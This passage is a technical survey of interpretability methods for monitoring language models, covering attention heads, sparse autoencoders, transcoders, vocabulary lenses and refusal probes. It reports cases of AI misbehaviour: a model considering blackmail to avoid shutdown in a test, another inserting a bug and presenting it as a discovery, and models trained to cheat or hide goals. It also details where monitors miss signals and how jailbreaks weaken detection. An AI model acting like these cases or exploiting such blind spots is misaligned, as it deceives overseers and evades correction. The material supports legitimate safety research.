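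Some heads combine the two roles. When Haiku completes the French version of "the opposite of small is", it uses heads that respond to an "opposite" feature at the query and an "adjective" feature at the key. These heads turn "small" into "large" as they move it. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" feature at the query, the model began to predict synonyms of "small". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar mechanism, in which the output pathway of a few heads linearly maps "large" to "small".

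Luger and colleagues also describe a head that compares places and tends to attend from a country to a city outside it. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the stream, a country and its own cities have a positive cosine similarity, 0.17 on average. After the head's query and key projections, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A researcher who compared only stream vectors would therefore have predicted the opposite behaviour.

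However, individual attributions do not establish a general rule. Another head links the two tokens into which the model splits a year, such as 1 and 776. From the attributions, the head seemed likely to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A monitor built on a few traced examples could have an equally arbitrary cut-off.

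### Conditions spread over heads and layers

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, 2025) presents preliminary evidence of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention feature over several heads, and each head takes part in many features. A condition computed this way would be harder to read from attention than one with its own head.

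A multi-token transcoder detects a feature at the source position, moves it with a learned mixture of the real heads' attention patterns, and writes it at the destination. One experiment compared transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model, to a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens with no apparent relation.

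Features also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and a separate SAE on each layer. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, were there, so the result may not hold for every pair of layers.

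Their results also suggest that where a head reads from and what it moves are coupled. Features trained on both together were easier to interpret than ordinary SAE features passed through a head, although the difference was small in one of the two comparisons. Coupling would help a residual-stream monitor, because the kind of content that arrives would be a clue to the condition under which the head moved it. In the two-position example, coupling corresponds to values that share a fixed part c.

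The way heads form their patterns was harder to decompose. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of one query feature and one key feature, but could not do so accurately with a reasonable number of pairs. About a thousand features for continuing repeated sequences accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features were available.

Conversely, one head can have several unrelated jobs. The head that links the parts of a year also links the parts of long words, and it attends from one line break to the previous one to measure the length of a line. In standard test tasks, *Beyond Components* finds overlapping functions within single heads, each along a different direction. A high attention weight in such a head does not show which condition caused it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He,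 Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses superposition by replacing an attention layer with a sparse one whose heads are easier to understand individually.

Superposition also creates redundancy. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed. They suspect that when those patterns can change, later heads take over when an earlier one stops attending.

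### Low-dimensional channels between heads

A head can affect where a later head attends only by writing along directions that the later head's queries or keys use. These directions are the closest counterpart in a transformer to the communication subspaces that Semedo found between V1 and V2. Researchers can calculate them from the model's weights.

The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits the query-key matrix W into simple parts, each with a strength σₖ, a query-side direction uₖ and a key-side direction vₖ. The score becomes

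score = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term in the sum multiplies one linear reading at the query position by one at the key position, like r and s in the two-position example. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so the sum has at most 64 terms. Apart from a small correction for bias terms, at least 704 dimensions of the stream at the query position have no effect on a given head's pattern.

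*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), an early study in this line, found that heads used far fewer than 64 dimensions to communicate. Merullo and colleagues studied the signals that four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small send to one of the name-copying heads in layer 9, using the two-name task from Makelov and colleagues' experiment. They measured how strongly the output matrix of one head feeds the query-key matrix of another. The scores for whole matrices were mostly noise, but when they split the output matrix into its 64 parts, one part often stood out, in one case by five standard deviations.

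Setting that single part to zero usually reduced the layer 9 head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%. A stronger test replaced the whole output of one early head with a multiple of one fixed vector. The choice of multiple determined whether the later head attended to the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were.

Makelov and colleagues had shown that patching a direction can create a pathway rather than reveal an existing one, so Merullo and colleagues also measured how patching affected the model's answers. Patching the channels reduced the score difference by 97.5% and switched 35% of answers, far more than patching the suspect direction in the layer 8 MLP did.

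A narrow channel can also limit what the model can do. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, repeated all but one, and asked for the missing one. The top three components of the early heads' output matrices spanned a three-dimensional space with a separate region for each position in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the channel to the right object's region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. The researchers did not find a low-dimensional channel for signals that heads send to later heads' keys, as opposed to their queries or values.

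Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked how many terms of the sum matter on a particular prompt. They discarded the largest set of terms that together contributed nothing to the score. When a head in GPT-2 Small placed more than half its attention on one token, typically 20 or fewer terms remained, often just two or three. Which terms remained depended on the prompt, so analyzing the model's weights alone would not have identified them.

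Franco and Crovella's next method, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), made the causal claim explicit. It looks for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing to it, without which the head would not have attended to the token. They found that the subspaces were consistently small, and that intervening on them affected the model's performance while leaving the stream vectors almost the same.

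*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces the successor method, which pairs each component with each direction and recalculates the actual attention weight after every removal. This produced smaller circuits, with the average number of connections for the two-name task in Gemma-2 2B falling from 7,086 to 215. Most signals now used a single direction. Removing signals often changed performance on the two-name task, even though the old and new stream vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. If the vector's length stays the same, the squared length of the change is only 2% of the vector's, so a small part of the activity can determine what happens downstream, as in V1.

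The directions also vary between kinds of prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the same layer 9 head receives markedly different signals at the same token depending on which of the two names comes first. A multilingual model uses many of the same components for translated prompts, but some of the signals are specific to one language. A linear probe fitted to a signal in English prompts might therefore miss it in French, even though the model uses the same heads. Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe each signal, and the descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

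*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found narrow channels in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The method requires a hypothesis about what a head is matching. The researchers average q kᵀ, a table of every query entry times every key entry, over query-key pairs that match in that respect, and separately over pairs that do not. The difference between the two averages isolates the match, and its rank shows how many dimensions the match uses.

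The researchers first trained small heads on artificial data with a known answer. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all the features, but failed when the head had to compress them. In Llama, they studied heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories tested used one dimension. When they swapped the five-dimensional category part of two keys, much, but not all, of the attention moved from one item to the other.

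Another set of prompts listed which object was in which box and asked where one of the objects was. Some heads matched the object by its place in the list, using two or three dimensions, and by its identity, using nine or ten. Swapping both of these subspaces moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. Some of the score came from other features, which Lee and colleagues did not identify.

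The analogy with the brain is limited here because Semedo's regression predicted V2 from V1 through one set of weights, whereas an attention score depends on two subspaces, one for each position. The query reading therefore acts like the modulating signal z in the earlier example, and a regression of the score on the key alone could miss a channel that is fully in use.

### Bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared the attention pattern and the residual stream on a task where the right computation is known. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open, called the top of the stack. The nesting can also be described by depth, which is the number of open brackets,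 and distance, which is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

Sharma and colleagues used linear probes to read depth and distance from the residual stream. On sequences like those in training, the probes' predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The researchers read the top of the stack directly from the attention pattern. In the second layer, about 98% or more of each closing bracket's attention went to the matching opener, compared with a little over 1% under uniform attention.

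They then tested which of these the models use, measuring accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the matching opener | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random position | −0.014 |
| Remove the two main distance dimensions from the stream | 0.000 |
| Remove two random dimensions from the stream | −0.197 |

Removing the depth direction also had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the attention route far more than on the directions found with probes.

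This supports the claim that attention performs the essential computation, but not the claim that the result is missing from the stream. A linear probe on the final block's stream identified the type of the top bracket with an accuracy of 1.000, even on sequences longer and deeper than those in training. The stream had to contain this information in some form, because the model computes its prediction from the final stream vector. When the researchers removed the probe's direction, the model's accuracy fell much less than when they blocked attention. This is more likely because the removal was incomplete than because the model didn't use the information.

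A bracket's type also carries less information than the attention pattern. The pattern shows which opener matched, but two open brackets can have the same type. Once the head has copied the type, the model can close the bracket without information about where the opener was, just as the rhyme head can copy a line break without recording the rhyme. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether a probe on the residual stream could recover the opener's position.

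Depth and distance do matter to the computation. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the right opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many dimensions they removed. The probes read the final block, after the second attention layer has chosen its target, so an intervention there can leave the answer intact even if the same information helped to choose the target earlier.

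The results were similar when the researchers trained the same kind of network to match verbs to subjects in sentences built from templates. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, so they had to block both layers. One of the bracket models had also learned to do the matching in its first layer, with similar accuracy. A monitor that reads a particular attention link would therefore have to locate it again after each training run, even for models with the same design and task.

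## What sparse autoencoders and vocabulary lenses leave out

A linear probe finds only properties that someone has thought to label. Auditors use sparse autoencoders and vocabulary lenses, which need no labels, to look for computation that nobody expected. These tools summarise an activation, and their design determines what they leave out.

### What the SAE objective favours

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write an SAE's two steps, from an activation vector x to the feature activations z and back, as

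z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + S(z)

The nonlinearity σ and the penalty S depend on the design. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty adds λ for each nonzero entry.

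This cost determines which signals are worth representing. Suppose x contains a signal of size c along a direction perpendicular to everything else in x. Including it lowers the squared error by c² and adds λ, so the objective improves only if c² is greater than λ. If the signal is present on a fraction p of tokens, the average improvement per token is p(c² − λ). Since the dictionary has a limited number of features, training tends to spend them on the signals with the largest improvement. Here are three invented signals, with λ = 1:

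| Signal | Share of tokens | Size c | Improvement per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item in a list | 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Trigger phrase | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Faint sign of deception | 1 in 10 | 0.5 | −0.075 |

A bigger dictionary might have room for the trigger phrase, but it would still omit the faint sign of deception unless the researchers lowered λ. An SAE can also miss a larger signal if it is spread over many directions. If a pattern has a total squared size of 10 spread evenly over 20 directions that vary independently, each direction contributes only 0.5, and the SAE drops them all.

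The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't account for how a signal affects the model's output. Franco and colleagues found attention signals that affected the model's performance when removed, even though removing them changed the residual-stream vector by only about 2% of its squared length. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance could omit such a signal completely.

The SAE also rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions, which limits how it can describe a nonlinear code. In the XOR example, where the stream stores a and b on separate axes, an SAE may learn features for a and b but none for their product. Strong sparsity pressure could instead produce one feature for each of the four combinations, because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. A researcher could then recover the product by grouping those features. In the example of a language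 axis whose magnitude encodes a password, the SAE could learn one feature per language, and the password would be visible only in how strongly that feature activates.

### The error that remains

Engels and colleagues studied what published SAEs fail to reconstruct. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used a linear map to try to predict the error, x − SAE(x), from the activation vector x. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction f and x contains c units of it, the error includes cf. A linear map can estimate c from x, as a linear probe would, and output cf. Errors from the SAE's thresholds, or from nonlinear representations in the model, should be harder to predict this way.

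The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues also tried a slower search for the best combination of existing features, which lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

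Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, the model became worse at predicting text. Adding back either part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its share.

The researchers then trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These modest differences suggest that the linear part holds more unlearned features.

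### Whether the error holds real features

If a general SAE misses features because they are rare, an SAE of the same size should find them when it trains on text where they are common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this by training SAEs on activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general ones at every level of sparsity, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, where a general SAE had features for words such as "often" and "get".

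This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that the general dictionary had no room for. The medical SAE would presumably do worse on other subjects. O'Neill and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that researchers trained on general text contained no features for a chat model's refusals, but SAEs trained on chat data did. A developer who wants features for misconduct may therefore need training text that contains misconduct, and such text is scarce.

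The nonlinear part is more controversial. It might contain codes that no sum of fixed directions can capture, or it might consist of the SAE's own mistakes. Its effect on the loss does not show which. Early work found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length, which suggested that the errors held something especially important. Later studies used the difference between two real activations as the comparison, and the gap disappeared. Restoring the nonlinear error may help only because it returns the vector to the range of inputs that later layers learned to process.

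There is also no unique list of features to check a dictionary against. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, according to work that O'Neill and colleagues cite. Whether a feature is "missing" therefore depends partly on which decomposition a researcher prefers.

The linear part of the error is less worrying for monitoring than it looks, because it is a linear function of x and a linear probe on the residual stream can still access it. If an SAE has no feature for deception, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the stream may still contain a direction that separates deceptive answers from honest ones.

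### Transcoders and skipped steps

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but its target is the update that an MLP layer computes from x:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Each feature connects a direction that the layer reads to a direction that it writes, so the features describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE on the stream describes the stream's accumulated contents. Reconstructing the layer's smaller update instead of the whole stream vector can also make weak signals easier to find. Suppose a layer writes a signal with a squared length of 1. The signal makes up 0.1% of a stream vector with a squared length of 1,000, but 10% of an update with a squared length of 10.

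A transcoder still omits much of what happens inside the layer. Activity in the output-null space does not change the update, so it does not affect the training objective. In a gated MLP, the transcoder can predict the product of the two readings without representing each one separately. It learns a sparse substitute for the layer, which may compute the same output in a different way. It also covers only MLP layers, not the conditions that attention heads compute.

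Anthropic's circuit-tracing work in 2025 used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can write to the predicted update of that layer and every later one. With zᵢ for the features that read at layer i, the prediction for layer j is

updateⱼ ≈ Σ over i ≤ j of W_dec(i→j) zᵢ

When the researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with this transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. To trace a particular prompt exactly, they added a correction at each layer for what the transcoder missed. An explanation can therefore depend partly on these corrections, which have no interpretation.

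Critics also argue that a cross-layer transcoder can skip real intermediate steps. Suppose the first MLP in a model detects x and writes p, and the second detects p and writes q. Ordinary transcoders need one active feature in each layer to reproduce this. A cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct it equally well with a single feature that detects x and writes both p and q, which halves the sparsity penalty.

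The resulting graph shows x leading directly to q, although in the model q depends on p. If p were the model's conclusion that it was being tested, the graph would still contain p, but changing p would appear to have no effect on q. The graph alone would not reveal this error, but researchers can catch it by changing p in the original model.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens does not account for how later layers change the way the model represents words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) correct for those layers with the Jacobian lens, named after the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector affects another.

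Let h_ℓ,t be the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. For each layer, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ at or after t, and a set of one thousand texts. The result is one matrix per layer, which estimates how a vector there typically affects the final vector at the current position and later ones. The lens then converts that estimate into scores for words:

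lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalisation. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream for one token. A high score for a token therefore means that the vector would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average across contexts.

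To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens gave "spider" a high rank in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this one made the intended new answer rank first for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

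On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered more of those steps than the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final predictions, and it tended to give the final answer early. On a question with the intermediate step Mars and the answer "red", it gave "red" from early in the model onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". A lens that predicts the output well can therefore show little of how the model reached it.

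Averaging also cancels effects that reverse between contexts, as it did for a linear probe across conversations and computer code, so the lens may not show a direction that matters in every context. By default, the derivatives include effects on where later heads attend, but holding the attention patterns fixed made little difference to the readings.

### Readings from audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the highest-ranked words at various points included "leverage", "threat" and "survival". Others, such as "fake" and "fictional", suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial.

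An intervention supported these readings. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments related to tests and simulations. The model then stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Recognising the test had therefore helped prevent blackmail, although the model still refused in most runs without recognising it.

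During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens ranked "panic" highly when the model changed course, and "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another case, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and ignored them without comment. The lens readings on those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

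The team also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The top words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answer to an ordinary request for a credit-card number checker. The second had a hidden aim of pleasing biased reward models, which score answers during training. For this model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither. Comparison models without the implanted behaviour showed almost no such words.

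These results show that the lens can reveal unspoken information about a model's situation and intentions. They don't show that a given word caused the behaviour, except where the researchers also intervened. An auditor who already knows that a model faked a bug will find "fake" easier to interpret than an auditor searching thousands of harmless sessions.

### Most features lie elsewhere

Only a few of the lens's word directions are strongly active at once. In the middle layers, around 25 are typically strongly active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that combine a few word directions.

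To see how much else the stream contains, they passed the directions of SAE features through the lens. They counted a feature as part of the J-space if its scores peaked sharply on a few words, but excluded features that mainly push the model to output a particular next token. At most about 15% of the features at any layer qualified. Most of the others represented syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

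The part that the lens reads can still have a disproportionate effect downstream, just as a smaller part of the activity matters most in V1. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for each unspoken intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

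A vocabulary lens may not show a quantity that the model needs for its task. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters the current line contains. It broke the lines at about the right place, but number words were almost entirely absent from the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at many positions, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

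The model thus used the character count in both tasks, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report the count or reason with it. The lens also missed grammatical information. A sentence in the past tense moved a linear probe for tense by six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the J-space part of the probe, yet the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Tense was therefore linearly readable from the residual stream even though the lens did not show it.

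Gurnee and colleagues call computations that bypass the J-space "automatic", and they warn that a well-practised form of misconduct could become automatic too. They cannot predict which tasks will bypass the J-space, and they do not claim that monitoring it is enough to detect every dangerous plan.

The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a concept without a short name may not appear clearly at all. Its output is an unordered list, so if the top words are "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reading doesn't show how the model relates them. Researchers can't make sense of some readings, including almost all of those from roughly the first third of the layers. It is unclear whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

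An extension called the template lens handles longer words. Researchers collect passages that lead up to a chosen word, average the activations just before it would appear, and compute the direction that best separates these activations from those before other words. They could then read "blackmail" as a whole. Researchers still have to choose the words in advance, and the method sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does.

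### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, gives a written description instead of a list of words. Its two parts, a verbalizer V and a reconstructor R, start as copies of the model under study. For a stream vector h, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, minimise the average of

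‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each vector, after which the autoencoders explain 30 to 40% of the variance. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the vector, which raises the variance explained to 60 to 80%.

Like an SAE, this method minimises squared error on the residual stream, so large components of the vector matter most. Capturing a signal that accounts for 0.5% of the variance can improve the reconstruction by at most about 0.5%, however important the signal is for safety. But the method's descriptions aren't limited to a fixed dictionary and don't have to represent the vector as a sum of separate features. A description can state that the model believes a user is testing it, where the Jacobian lens might give only "user", "test" and "fake".

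An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message in which the user mentioned drinking vodka. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens showed no specifically Russian words at those earlier positions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which supports the descriptions. Following this lead, they found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

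However, the verbalizer's descriptions can be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer something from the vector that the original model never computed. As with a nonlinear probe, its output can still be useful for raising an alarm, but it is weaker evidence of what the original model was computing.

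Researchers can test whether a description bears on the model's output by editing it. In one experiment, they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the residual stream changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This suggests that the description captured some, but not all, of what the model used.

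Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoder as tools for an automated auditor assessing 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. With the lens, the auditor did about as well as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and clearly worse on two, including the language-switching transcript, where it scored 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9. The test favours the autoencoder because earlier findings made with it served as the correct answers.

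### Hidden steps across filler tokens

*Reading Between the Dots*, published in July 2026, measures how much the logit lens can recover when a model's visible output contains no reasoning. The researchers gave the large open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions followed by dots, a counting sequence or other filler, and required them to answer without writing out their reasoning. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, so the extra positions let the model do useful computation.

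To decode this computation, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They subtracted the average scores across examples to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, then combined the remaining scores. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model, which judged what the intermediate values were. The method needs no labelled examples.

It recovered the intermediate values with 82 to 94% accuracy across both models and four kinds of task. Without the judge, the correct value was among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of examples. The researchers then removed the true values from the judge's list and found that its success had come from choosing among the listed tokens rather than guessing the answer to the task.

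The readings also helped explain the model's mistakes. For a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number appeared early in the filler and the second appeared later. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

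To check whether the filler positions affected the answer, the researchers transplanted the keys and values stored at those positions from one question to another. Both questions had the same number to add but required the model to recall different facts. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question that the keys and values came from rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For questions with two facts, transplanting only the positions where the lens had found one of the numbers produced most of the effect, and the other filler positions contributed almost nothing.

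This is good evidence that the lens identified the right positions, but a transplant moves everything stored there, including information the lens does not read. A Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 found the three values in the two-fact task at the same layers and positions, with accuracy within two percentage points. The study's caveat about attention patterns and directions that the unembedding ignores applies to both lenses. They could recover the number an attention head had moved, but not why the head had selected it.

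## Whether safety-relevant information is readable in the residual stream

Developers want monitors to detect harmful requests, lies and actions that a user has forbidden. In several experiments, linear probes on the residual stream have detected properties like these with an AUC above 0.95. This accuracy doesn't establish that the model relies on the information the probe reads, so researchers test that by changing activations and observing what the model then does.

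### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

To refuse a request for help making a bomb, a chat model has to distinguish it from a harmless request and use that distinction to produce a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng et al.) measures which layers contribute to each step. It covers 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

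The researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only one layer's module update. They also computed a separability gain, which compares probes on the stream just before and just after the update. With x for the stream entering a block, x′ for the stream after attention and x″ for the stream after the MLP,

attention gain = AUC[x′] − AUC[x]

MLP gain = AUC[x″] − AUC[x′]

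An update can have a high AUC but no gain if it repeats information already in the stream. Suppose a probe on x′ has an AUC of 0.95 and the MLP writes a copy of the same information. A probe on the MLP's update alone might also reach 0.95, but adding the update would not make the stream more separable.

Weng and colleagues found that, averaged over layers, probes for harmfulness did better on attention updates than on MLP updates in all 36 models, with the largest difference in the early layers. Early attention updates also made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate in the residual stream. MLP updates carried information about harmfulness too, but adding them to the stream left separability about the same or slightly lower. Weng and colleagues suggest that this information may already be in the stream that the MLP layers read. A linear probe on the stream after attention therefore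 seems to lose little by ignoring what the MLP writes about harmfulness. The experiment did not cover MLP hidden activations or attention patterns, so it does not test for computation that the layers never write to the stream.

To measure refusal, the researchers applied the logit lens to the stream. They compared the scores z of tokens typical of refusals with those of tokens typical of compliance:

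R(x) = log Σ exp(z over refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z over compliance tokens)

An update's refusal writing is the change in R when the model adds that update to the residual stream. The researchers subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a layer that pushes equally towards refusal on every prompt scores zero. Further training increased the total refusal writing of the MLP layers in all 18 pairs and of the attention layers in 12 of them. It also made the writing more consistent and more specific to refusal, and made it occur later.

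| Refusal writing | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: negative writing divided by positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Attention: negative writing divided by positive | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP: positive writing relative to control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention: positive writing relative to control words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

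Meanwhile, probes became no better overall at reading harmfulness. The base models already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and further training mainly strengthened the link from that distinction to refusal. A probe can therefore detect harmfulness at a depth where the residual stream contains little sign of refusal.

The same holds over time in models that reason before answering. In six Qwen models, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. The MLP layers wrote little refusal signal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but a great deal just before the first word of the answer.

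Interventions linked the two steps. The researchers took attention updates from a run on a harmful prompt and inserted them into a run on a matched harmless prompt. With reasoning turned off, this raised Gemma 4 12B's refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. When the researchers also restored selected later MLP updates to their original values, refusals fell to 16. Qwen3 8B refused 11 requests without intervention, 39 after the insertion and 14 after the restoration. Measured by R, the restoration removed 64 to 87% of the effect in these two models and Llama 3.1 8B, but at most 19% in Qwen3.5 9B. With reasoning turned on, the intervention hardly changed behaviour.

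In a separate test on new prompts, restoring attention updates at the same later layers removed at most 19% of the effect, and in two of three models it made the effect larger. Restoring randomly chosen later MLP layers also removed 30 to 84% of the effect. The evidence therefore supports a route from attention to later MLPs but does not show that it depends on a few specific layers. That route runs through the residual stream, so at least part of the information that drives refusal in these models passes through where monitors read.

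Weng and colleagues combined both measurements in a tool called Sentinel. Its perception score P averages harmfulness probes over selected attention updates, and its decision score D averages refusal writing over selected MLP layers. Harmful prompts that a model correctly refuses score high on both. Jailbreaks differ in which score they lower. The ReNeLLM attack, which wraps a request inside another task, had the lowest P and the highest success rate. Two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, had a higher P but a low D. A harmfulness probe would therefore have a stronger signal for detecting PAIR and AutoDAN than for detecting ReNeLLM. The low P for ReNeLLM could mean that the model did not represent the request as harmful, or that it did so in a form the probe had not learned.

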